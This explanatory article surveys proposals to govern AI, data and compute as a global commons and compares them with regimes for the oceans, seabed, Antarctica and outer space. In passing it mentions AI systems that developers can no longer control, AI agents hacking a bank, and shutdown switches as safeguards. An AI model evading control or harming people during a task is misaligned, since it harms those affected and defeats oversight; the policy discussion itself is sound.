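# Treating AI as a Global Commons: Comparisons with the Oceans, Antarctica, Space and the Atmosphere

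## What is a global commons?

A global commons is an area or resource that no state owns and all may use. The usual examples are the high seas with the deep seabed, Antarctica, outer space and the atmosphere. Some UN, academic and policy writers now propose governing artificial intelligence (AI), or the data and computing power behind it, in a similar way. They do not all mean the same thing by this, partly because lawyers use "global commons" to talk about who has authority over something, while economists use "commons" to talk about what happens to a resource when many people use it. Borders hardly matter in the economic sense, so a village pasture inside one country can be a commons.

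### Areas beyond national jurisdiction

*Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report on international cooperation by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, gives the standard legal list of four global commons that lie beyond national jurisdiction: the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. Guterres conceded that the term has no agreed definition, and in the same paragraph he used it more loosely for natural or cultural resources that "are shared by and benefit us all". This looser definition could include many things that are not on the list.

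Even these four commons fit the definition unevenly. The statement that no state owns them is almost literally true of the high seas and outer space, but only roughly true of Antarctica and the atmosphere. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty suspends those claims without settling them. Every state has sovereignty over the air above its territory, although the air itself moves across borders.

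Some writers also count cyberspace as a global commons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (2000) summarises a talk in which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed the same four and argued that technology had created new common spaces, such as the Internet. This stretches the legal sense of the term, since the Internet's cables and servers mostly have owners and lie within the territory of individual states. Ostrom approached the subject through economics, where whether something is a commons is a separate question from who owns it.

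### Four types of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it at reasonable cost. Combining these properties gives four types of goods.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: the fish in an ocean |
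| **Not rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

Rivalry and excludability both come in degrees. A cinema becomes rival once it fills up, and open grazing land becomes excludable once fencing is cheap enough. A good can therefore move from one category to another as technology or crowding changes, without any change in the law.

The legal commons include both common-pool resources and public goods. Fish on the high seas are a common-pool resource. So is the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, because each tonne that a power station emits uses some of it up. The stable climate that results from low emissions is a public good, because one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's and no one can exclude a country from it.

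### Hardin's pasture

Common-pool resources are the category that worries economists, and the usual explanation comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herder decides how many cattle to keep. Hardin put the owner's gain from one more animal at nearly +1 and the owner's share of the resulting overgrazing at only a fraction of −1, so the owner gains by adding the animal.

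Suppose ten herders share the pasture. An extra animal earns its owner 1 but does damage worth 1.5, which is split equally among all ten, so each loses 0.15. The owner gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, while the group as a whole loses 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The owner's gain from adding an animal is the same whatever the other nine do, so each herder adds one. Each then earns 1 but loses 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which leaves every herder 0.5 worse off than if none of them had added an animal.

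More generally, suppose there are *n* herders, and adding an animal brings its owner a gain *g* but causes total damage *d*, shared equally by all the herders. The owner adds the animal whenever *g* is greater than *d*/*n*, but the group loses whenever *d* is greater than *g*. The trap therefore occurs when *d* is between *g* and *ng*. For ten herders and a gain of 1, that means any damage between 1 and 10. With a thousand herders the upper limit is 1,000, which is part of why commons problems look so much worse at the scale of the planet.

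The same calculation shows how the usual remedies work. A single owner of the whole pasture would bear the full cost of 1.5 and so would not buy the animal. A fee above 0.85 per animal would also stop the ten herders from buying. Hardin favoured private property, "or something formally like it", for resources that people take from, and laws or taxes for those that nobody can fence. He described his general approach as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

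Hardin applied his argument to the oceans as well as to village pastures. He complained that maritime nations still followed the slogan of the "freedom of the seas" while driving one species of fish and whale after another towards extinction. He saw pollution as the reverse problem, in which people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory that discharges waste into a river saves the whole cost of treating it but bears only a small part of the harm.

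### Ostrom's correction

Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on the commons, accepted Hardin's arithmetic but disputed how often it applies. Hardin's pasture is under open access, meaning that anyone may use it and no rules limit their use. But many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals have a known group of users who keep outsiders out and limit their own use. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, therefore distinguishes the type of resource from the type of ownership. A common-pool resource may belong to a group, to individuals or firms, or to a government, or it may be under open access, which is the only one of these arrangements that leads more or less reliably to ruin.

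Satellite images of the grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet showed that about three-quarters of the pasture on the Russian side had degraded, compared with more than a third on the Chinese side and a tenth on the Mongolian side. Russia and China had settled herders permanently in state-owned collectives, and China had later divided the land among households. Mongolia had let its herders keep moving between seasonal pastures as a group. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the three countries differ in many ways besides their property rules.

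The evidence from Nepal is firmer. It covers 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems and 21 government-owned ones, and includes how intensively farmers cropped the land, where 100% means that all of it was cropped for one full season. At the far end of the canals, where water runs short first, cropping intensity was 237% in the farmers' systems and 182% in the government's, although the government had built with concrete and steel and the farmers with mud, stone and timber. Government ownership was still associated with less water at the far end after the analysis accounted for system size, the slope of the land and other water sources.

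Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the lasting arrangements shared and did not find any. She found more general regularities, which she called design principles, eight in all. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them for AI. Three give the flavour:

- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
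- Penalties for breaking the rules are graduated, in proportion to the seriousness of the offence.

Governing a commons requires rules for how users share the resource, as well as limits on who can use it. Ostrom and colleagues note that catch limits in the north Pacific halibut fishery protected the stock for decades, but boats still raced one another for shares of the catch. The race caused waste, endangered crews and lowered the quality of the fish until regulators gave individuals tradable quotas.

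In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake had been to omit the word "unmanaged". But he still recognised only two ways of managing a commons, socialism and private enterprise, which excluded the self-governing groups that were the focus of Ostrom's fieldwork.

Ostrom was cautious about extending her findings to the global commons. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, self-management works best where users depend on the resource, trust one another, can easily check its condition and can see where it ends. Few of these conditions hold for the planet as a whole. Ostrom and colleagues add that treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins, and that villagers who ruined a pasture could once move to another, while humanity has only one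 planet. The first design principle is also hard to apply, because it calls for a line between users and outsiders, and a global commons in the legal sense is open to all.

### Heritage, province, concern

International law has three similar-sounding phrases with quite different consequences. The strongest is "common heritage of humankind". A resource with this status belongs to humanity as a whole, no state or company may appropriate it, and those who exploit it must share the gains. The main example is the minerals of the deep seabed, under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The fish in the water above do not have this status, and ships of any state may catch them, subject to conservation duties. Governing AI "like the oceans" could therefore mean following either set of rules.

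Article I of the United Nations' Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) calls "the exploration and use of outer space" the "province of all mankind". The phrase applies to an activity and does not say who owns space itself. States must carry out that activity for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development, and all states are free to take part. The article sets no formula for dividing the proceeds, and countries with rockets gain much more from this freedom than countries without them. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states have joined, tried to go further by calling for benefits to be shared equitably.

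The weakest of the three is "common concern of humankind". The 1992 climate convention applies it to changes in the Earth's climate, and the biodiversity convention of the same year applies it to the conservation of living things. It gives everyone a legitimate interest in a problem and supports a duty to cooperate, but it doesn't transfer ownership. A state keeps its sovereign rights over its own forests even though what happens to them is a common concern. Because states keep these rights, the term can apply to things inside national borders.

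The term "global public good" often appears beside these three, but it comes from economics and is not a legal status, so it does not by itself transfer rights or create duties. *Our Common Agenda* uses it for goods that no state can adequately provide alone and that concern the welfare of all humanity, from peace to the rules of civil aviation. Public goods are typically underprovided because people can enjoy them without paying, while common-pool resources are typically overused. Underprovision calls for funding and overuse calls for limits, so a writer who confuses the two terms also changes the implied remedy, perhaps without noticing.

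Ostrom and colleagues counted the World Wide Web among common-pool resources, while Guterres, writing for the United Nations, called the Internet a global public good in a passage headed "Reclaiming the digital commons". Both descriptions can be right if they concern different parts of the Internet. A cable can carry only so much traffic at once, but reading a web page doesn't use it up.

### The layers of AI

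AI also has parts, any of which might be called a commons. Garrido-Merchán divides AI's resources into five layers: data, compute, models and their weights, knowledge and evaluation (including the benchmarks researchers use to test systems), and energy.

Data here means the text, images and other records from which an AI system learns. Developers have assembled it from the writing and pictures of a large part of humanity, most of whom had no say in this. Treating data as a commons would mean pooling it under agreed rules about who may use it and on what terms.

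Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. A few firms and states control the largest clusters. A compute commons would give other people a share of computing time, for instance on publicly funded supercomputers.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the system and copy it. A commons in weights could mean publishing the file for anyone to download, or keeping it secured with many parties sharing control over it.

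The five layers are inputs to AI, so they don't include the risks it creates. Many arguments for international control start from those risks. A cyberattack carried out with an AI system, or a system that its developers can no longer control, could do damage in countries that had no part in building the system. This is comparable to Hardin's example of a polluted river, because the developer gains while others bear the damage.

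## Who has proposed treating AI, data or compute as a commons?

Writers described AI as a commons years before chatbots brought it wide public attention. Khong and Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, cite a 2017 paper titled "Artificial intelligence as a commons" and a 2018 one titled "Artificial intelligence as global commons". Some later proposals would make AI as a whole a commons, and others only the data or the chips. Two of the more detailed proposals model their institutions on ones from nuclear energy or satellite communications and do not give AI the status of a commons.

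### AI as a whole

The broadest recent proposal is *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet Planetary Health* in March 2026. It sorts the risks of AI into social, planetary and safety domains, and argues for governing AI as a global commons because these domains affect one another and share some root causes, including the pursuit of monopoly power in AI. For example, a company racing to dominate the market might build data centres faster, which raises emissions, and spend less time on testing, which raises the risk of accidents. An environmental regulator could make the data centres cleaner without changing the company's incentive to race. The commons label is therefore mainly an argument for coordination.

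Creutzig and colleagues propose regulating data, energy and compute, three of the five layers on Garrido-Merchán's list. They also want limits on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), incentives for social media algorithms that reduce polarisation, and attention to global equity. Such rules would affect AI developers and social media companies first. But a government could impose most of them on companies in its own territory without changing who owns anything, and in summarising their case, Creutzig and colleagues name no coordinating body and no formula for sharing gains. In legal terms, their proposal is closer to a common concern than to a common heritage.

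The political scientist Denise Garcia applies the idea to weapons in *A global framework to govern military AI* (2023). Her framework has three pillars. The first is an international norm on the peaceful use of AI, which includes treating AI as a "global common" and adopting a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The second is precaution, including an assessment of the risk that military AI destabilises relations between states. The third is a set of precedents: the law of the sea, the repair of the ozone layer, cooperation in the Arctic, Antarctica and outer space, the ban on nuclear tests, and earlier rules against particular methods of warfare.

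Only the treaty would change anything for armed forces, and it doesn't depend on calling military AI a commons. States have banned chemical weapons, which they made and stored themselves, without first calling them a commons. Garcia also describes military AI as a global public good. This is hard to reconcile with the economists' definition, because one side's military advantage is by nature not shared with the other. The phrase makes more sense if the public good is the stability that comes from restraint.

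### Data and the components of AI

Amandeep Singh Gill, now the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, was working at the Graduate Institute in Geneva when he suggested that viewing data and AI as global commons could be crucial to making them benefit all of humanity (Gill, 2021). He thought efforts to govern AI were too fragmented and recommended a shared vocabulary, shared values and digital public infrastructure.

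He gave a fuller account the same year with Stefan Germann of the Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation. In *Conceptual and normative approaches to AI governance for a global digital ecosystem*, Gill and Germann (2021) call for a "distributed but coordinated global digital commons", which is very different from a treaty area such as the deep seabed. Data would be stored in a hub-and-spoke network, close to the people who collected it. Apart from a few critical national databases, they oppose central stores of data, because these are easier to hack and powerful outsiders could exploit them. They want to avoid a "neo-colonial" division of labour in which some countries supply the data and the problems while technologically advanced countries supply the solutions.

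Authority would also be layered. International rules would set a binding minimum for protecting personal data. More specific rules would cover particular situations, such as sharing disease data during a pandemic, and at the lowest level individuals would get help understanding the consequences of their data choices. National law would apply where international norms stop, and technical and ethical standards would apply where national law is unclear.

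Gill and Germann hope to make problems such as antibiotic resistance easier to study. Insurers and hospitals have records of antibiotic prescriptions, but they keep them in data warehouses where researchers can't use them. Gill and Germann call this "missed use", and they want governments to worry about it as much as about misuse, or about data that nobody collects, such as records of the millions of births that go unregistered. In practice, hospitals and insurers would have to make their records compatible and open them to outsiders under privacy rules.

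The complaint here is that data is underused, rather than overused like Hardin's pasture, so a limit on use would make the problem worse. Gill and Germann concede that rules for cross-border data are a critical missing piece, and that countries may have to rely on ad hoc arrangements for the foreseeable future. Without such rules, the network would have hubs and spokes within countries but few connections between countries.

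Khong and Mon, two legal scholars at Malaysian universities, propose giving the basic components of AI development the status of common heritage, the strongest of the legal terms. They describe this development as applying an algorithm to a dataset to produce a model, and they call its basic components an "intellectual common". Common heritage status would free those components from intellectual property rights. A university or start-up could then build on a component without paying for a licence or risking a lawsuit, and the firm that made it could no longer charge for permission to use it.

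They hope the scheme would lead to more experimentation, so humanity would gain through access rather than a share of anyone's revenue. But the scheme wouldn't guarantee access, because ending a company's exclusive right to a model doesn't oblige the company to hand over a copy. A firm that keeps its model weights on its own servers can still refuse to let anyone download them. Forcing firms to publish their weights would be a much bigger step than changing copyright or patent law.

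The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signatories, similarly argues that AI rests on a "common inheritance" of knowledge, culture, language and publicly funded research. It calls on those who benefit from AI to help pay for a permanent, unconditional income for everyone. Companies would keep their data and models, so the public would share the benefits of AI without owning it in common. For now, the proposal relies on voluntary commitments.

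The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose experts served in a personal capacity, also supported data commons. The third of five guiding principles in its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is that AI governance should develop "in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons". The report recommends a global AI data framework and a global fund for AI. It applies the word "commons" to data in that principle but does not extend it to AI.

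Some civil-society groups want the UN to go further. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Forum and the Global South Alliance call for data rules that deliver global equity. They object that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have little say over it. They want to apply to AI the climate-law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every country has duties but richer countries, which did more to cause the problem, must do more. This would presumably put the largest duties on the United States and China.

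### Shared computing power

The same coalitions want investment in "global public compute". They estimate that a handful of US and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

Participants at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the United Nations hosted on 23 November 2026, proposed a more specific version of the idea. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. Xinhua's report gives no size or budget for the pools. The summit also issued a non-binding Call to Action urging more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

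A basic level of compute could be enough for a small country to test other people's systems, though not to train one that competes with the best. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report from before the summit, Gill said that many countries lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere and to prepare for incidents. He cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Local testing is also useful because a developer in California may never find the faults a model has in other languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), also from UN News, says that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles.

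Pooling chips can shorten computing jobs even when it adds no chips. Suppose ten countries each pay for 100 chips. Instead of using its own 100 all year, each country could use all 1,000 for a tenth of the year, or about five weeks, and finish a job that might otherwise have taken twelve months. The total amount of computing would be the same.

Countries that share chips need a schedule and a way of settling disputes, as farmers who share an irrigation canal do, because the arrangement fails if everyone wants the chips in the same weeks. In economic terms, compute is a private good, because an hour on a chip used by one person is unavailable to anyone else, and the owner of a data centre can easily lock people out. It becomes a commons only when its owners decide to share it.

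*Science, common goods and digital sovereignty* makes a similar proposal for researchers, with international scientific bodies leading a move to community-owned AI infrastructure run as an "Open Commons". The precedents are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva funded jointly by its member states, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. CERN has to ration time on its machines, while one more reader costs Wikipedia almost nothing. Shared compute would also have to be rationed, but the models and data that researchers produced with it could circulate more freely, as Wikipedia articles do.

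### Borrowed institutions

Some proposals for international control of AI don't depend on treating it as a commons. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) starts from nuclear energy, where states first proposed something like common ownership. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control of atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the operation of power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower instead offered states help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for commitments not to seek the bomb. That offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

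Chesterman models a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the later bargain. It would spread the benefits of AI and coordinate the enforcement of a few "red lines", most obviously against weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. Industry would still write the standards for ordinary risks, since best practice changes faster than legislation. Chesterman doesn't trust companies to keep to the red lines on their own, and he leaves most enforcement to states. Every participating country would ban certain kinds of system, but developers would still answer mainly to their own governments. He counts the global commons among the precedents worth studying, alongside the bans on slavery and on certain weapons and drugs.

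*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a project that would be jointly owned, though only by a small group. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier systems outside the project and hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

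| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals who buy in | 23% |

Votes would be based on equity, although only countries could vote. With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need at least five other founders to pass these, but it could veto them because the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. As a safeguard against a US takeover, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

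A country outside the project is in good standing if it agrees not to train frontier models. In return it gets cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the 10%. Half of the 10% is divided equally among the qualifying countries and half by population. The equal division matters a great deal to small states. If 150 countries with 5 billion people qualified and the project paid out $100 billion in profit, they would share $10 billion. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, would receive about $33.6 million, compared with about $560,000 if the money were divided by population alone.

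Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. The project is therefore a club whose power comes from exclusion, whereas a global commons is open to all. The 10% resembles benefit-sharing under common heritage, but outsiders would receive it as payment for staying out of the race and could lose it.

The note calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It argues that a UN-led project would be more legitimate but would involve more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council. The author describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

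### The words that officials use

The UN has set up versions of two bodies that its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2024. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The advisers wanted a panel to report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and they cited the UN's climate science panel as a precedent. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The advisers had found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven earlier international AI initiatives and only seven belonged to all of them. The Dialogue seems to have reached many of those 118, since Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never before joined any discussion on AI.

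The advisers called the pooling of scientific knowledge about AI a "global public good", which fits the economic definition well. A panel that pools knowledge and a forum where governments talk do not require anyone to share data or chips.

The official phrase at Bridgetown was "AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica, Guterres wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Gill, who had called AI a global commons five years earlier, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and added that countries could use it to build their national safety infrastructure. The agenda left out military uses of AI, the subject of Garcia's framework, although Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous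 weapons there.

Chinese sources also use terms other than "global commons". *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "multilateral framework" and "capacity-building" but not "global commons". It reports what others said, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's own preferences. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is better evidence, and it describes AI as a potential international public good.

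Whether a government calls AI a public good or common heritage affects what it owes other countries. A government that calls AI a public good can meet its own standard by publishing a model, training foreign officials or paying into a fund, while keeping its chips and companies. If it accepted AI as common heritage, it would have to give up exclusive claims and share the proceeds, and poorer countries could demand their share as a right. Governments with large AI industries therefore have an obvious reason to prefer "public good". Poorer countries may benefit sooner under that term, since a fund needs only willing donors, but they will get only what the donors choose to give.

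In everyday use, "public good" also means the general welfare. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, seem to intend this meaning when they urge governments to manage AI for the public good. Using the term this way commits a speaker to even less, because it implies no position on who should own AI or pay for it.

At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale. Barbados could claim these rights as a customer, without owning any share of the technology, provided the companies still wanted to sell to a country of its size. Guterres urged member states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December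 2026, so his successor will have to see it through.

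## How are the oceans, Antarctica, space and the atmosphere governed?

Garcia and Chesterman both look to the global commons for precedents for governing AI. The four regimes offer very different precedents, and even within the oceans, the high seas and the seabed below them have separate rules.

### The high seas

Spain and Portugal once claimed whole oceans. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1609 that nobody could own the sea, and his view prevailed, although coastal states have since gained control over much of it. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each coastal state control fishing and mining up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the waters beyond are the high seas. Fleets catch most of the world's fish within the 200-mile zones.

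Under Part VII of the *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, ships of all states may sail, fish, lay cables and do research on the high seas. Each ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Fishing limits mostly come from regional bodies, and members can often opt out of quotas they dislike. In 1995 the European Union rejected its quota of Greenland halibut off Newfoundland and set itself one about five times as large. Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, outside Canadian waters. Spain sued, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction. Fishing had been profitable for centuries before these limits existed, so every fleet already had a catch it wanted to protect.

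The high seas biodiversity agreement, in force since 17 January 2026, fills some of the gaps. Its parties can create protected areas by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. They must also assess the environmental effects of planned activities and share the benefits of marine genetic resources, such as compounds used in new drugs. But they can't overrule the regional fishing bodies, and the United States has signed the agreement without ratifying it. The agreement's principles include both the common heritage of humankind and the freedoms of the high seas, because neither side in the negotiations would give up its preferred phrase.

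### The deep seabed

In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed should be common heritage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted his idea in *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* and put the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, in charge of the minerals on humanity's behalf. These rules were written before any commercial mining of the deep seabed, which still has not begun.

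A company that wants to explore needs a state to sponsor it. It submits a plan of work to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members advise a Council of 36 states. If the Commission recommends approval, the plan goes through unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its voting groups, votes against it. An applicant for a new site normally has to offer an area big enough for two mines. The Authority keeps half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company.

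In *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, a US group that opposes deep-sea mining, counts 31 exploration contracts held by 21 contractors. Seventeen are for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of rock on the seabed contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

The Authority has not licensed any mining, because its members have not finished writing the rules. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), they still disagree about liability, environmental costs and much else, and 46 states want a moratorium or pause. Many contractors have slowed their exploration and blame the missing rules.

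The convention requires the Authority to share the proceeds equitably, but its members haven't agreed how. They are considering a common heritage fund as well as direct payments to states. The proceeds may be small. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a model in which land-based mining loses $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year.

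### Mining outside the Authority

The United States has never joined the convention, although a 1994 agreement rewrote the mining rules to meet the objections of developed countries. In July 2026, the members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14285* (2025), in which he told officials to speed up licences and permits for seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction under a 1980 US law. He also requested a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the licensing. According to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, updated in July 2026, Lockheed Martin holds two exploration licences from 1984, and no company has a permit for commercial mining.

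The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to be the first. In March 2026 its US subsidiary applied to NOAA for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Conservation groups including the Center for Biological Diversity sued in September, after NOAA certified the company's application to explore, an early step towards a licence. According to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026), the company expected a decision by mid-December.

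The United States has long argued that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, and that a treaty can't bind a country that hasn't joined it. The second point is a well-established rule of treaty law. The Authority's defenders reply that the ban on appropriating the seabed covers every state, and that acceptance by more than 170 members has made it customary law, which binds non-members too. At the July meeting, members discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal, for an opinion on unilateral mining, but reached no consensus. Even without an opinion, members have some leverage. The convention bars them from recognising rights to minerals mined outside its rules, so a company might find it hard to process or sell metals mined this way in their territory.

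The Authority also has trouble enforcing its rules on its own contractors. Two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In January 2026 its Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors about anything that might breach their obligations. All reported nothing, and the two subsidiaries then sued the Authority over the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious proceedings brought before the Chamber. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and clarify its questions. Within a week the Council had extended the Nauru company's contract, although Greenpeace objected that data gathered under the contract had been used in the American application. Several states said the extension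 did not prejudge the inquiry.

### Antarctica

Seven states (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claimed parts of Antarctica before the 1959 treaty, and some of their claims overlap. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) adds that the United States and Russia each maintain a "basis of claim". Under Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken these positions, and no state may make a new claim. A country that builds a base therefore gains no legal title to the land and does not weaken another state's claim to it.

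The parties to the Antarctic Treaty share access to the continent for science and other peaceful purposes, and they must make their scientific results freely available as far as they can. Under Article VII, each voting party may appoint its own nationals as observers to inspect the others' stations, which must be open to them at all times. American observers can visit a Chinese base without first showing grounds for suspicion, and vice versa. Observers can only report what they find, and each government deals with violations by its own people.

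Only the "consultative" parties to the Antarctic Treaty can vote, and they decide by consensus (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013). They are the 12 original signatories and the countries that have since shown a serious research programme, 29 in all in 2025. In the 1980s, Malaysia attacked this arrangement at the UN as a club of the few and wanted the continent governed for all humanity. The consultative parties refused, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. No major power has stayed out, probably because a research programme is a small commitment in return for a veto.

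In 1988, after six years of talks, the Antarctic Treaty parties agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under licence. Australia and France then turned against it, and in 1991 the parties adopted *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. From that year any consultative party may call for a review conference, but the ban stays in place unless a binding set of mining rules replaces it. Nobody was making money from Antarctic minerals in 1991, so no company lost a business. Whalers and sealers, by contrast, had emptied much of the Southern Ocean of whales and seals before governments restrained them.

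The exception for research is hard to police. Russian ships have run seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea that Russia calls science and critics call prospecting for oil. The need for consensus is a bigger problem, because any consultative party can block a decision. China and Russia have blocked Canada's request to become a consultative party, and China blocked special protection for emperor penguins in 2022. Both disputes were still unresolved when the parties met in Hiroshima in May 2026. In 2024, members of the related fisheries commission failed to renew a rule that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean, across several areas. The following year the fleet hit the overall limit for the first time and had to stop early.

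### Outer space

Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, when there were no territorial claims to freeze. Article II prohibits national appropriation of outer space by any means. The only notable challenge came in 1976, when a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory, but other states ignored the claims.

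Article VI makes each state responsible for its nationals' activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. Another article makes the launching state liable for damage. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Governments also penalise their own operators. In 2023, the US communications regulator fined the television company Dish $150,000 for failing to move an old satellite to its agreed disposal orbit. There is no international inspectorate. States may visit each other's bases on the Moon, but only with notice and on a reciprocal basis, so the right to inspect is weaker than in Antarctica.

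A UN committee of more than 100 states discusses new rules for space, but it decides by consensus, so it mostly produces voluntary guidelines. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and some orbital positions, largely in order of application. SpaceX has put thousands of satellites into low orbit under American licences, and no international body has decided how many satellites those orbits can safely hold. Each operator gains from launching another satellite but shares the added collision risk with everyone else, as in Hardin's pasture.

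The Moon Agreement makes the Moon's resources common heritage and calls for states to set up a mining regime once mining is about to become feasible. But only 17 states have belonged to it since Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Without an international regime, some countries have passed their own laws. A 2015 US law gives American companies ownership of whatever they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. In an executive order of April 2020, President Trump declared that the United States does not view outer space "as a global commons". The order did not change American duties under the 1967 treaty, but it signalled that the United States would oppose anything like a Seabed Authority for the Moon.

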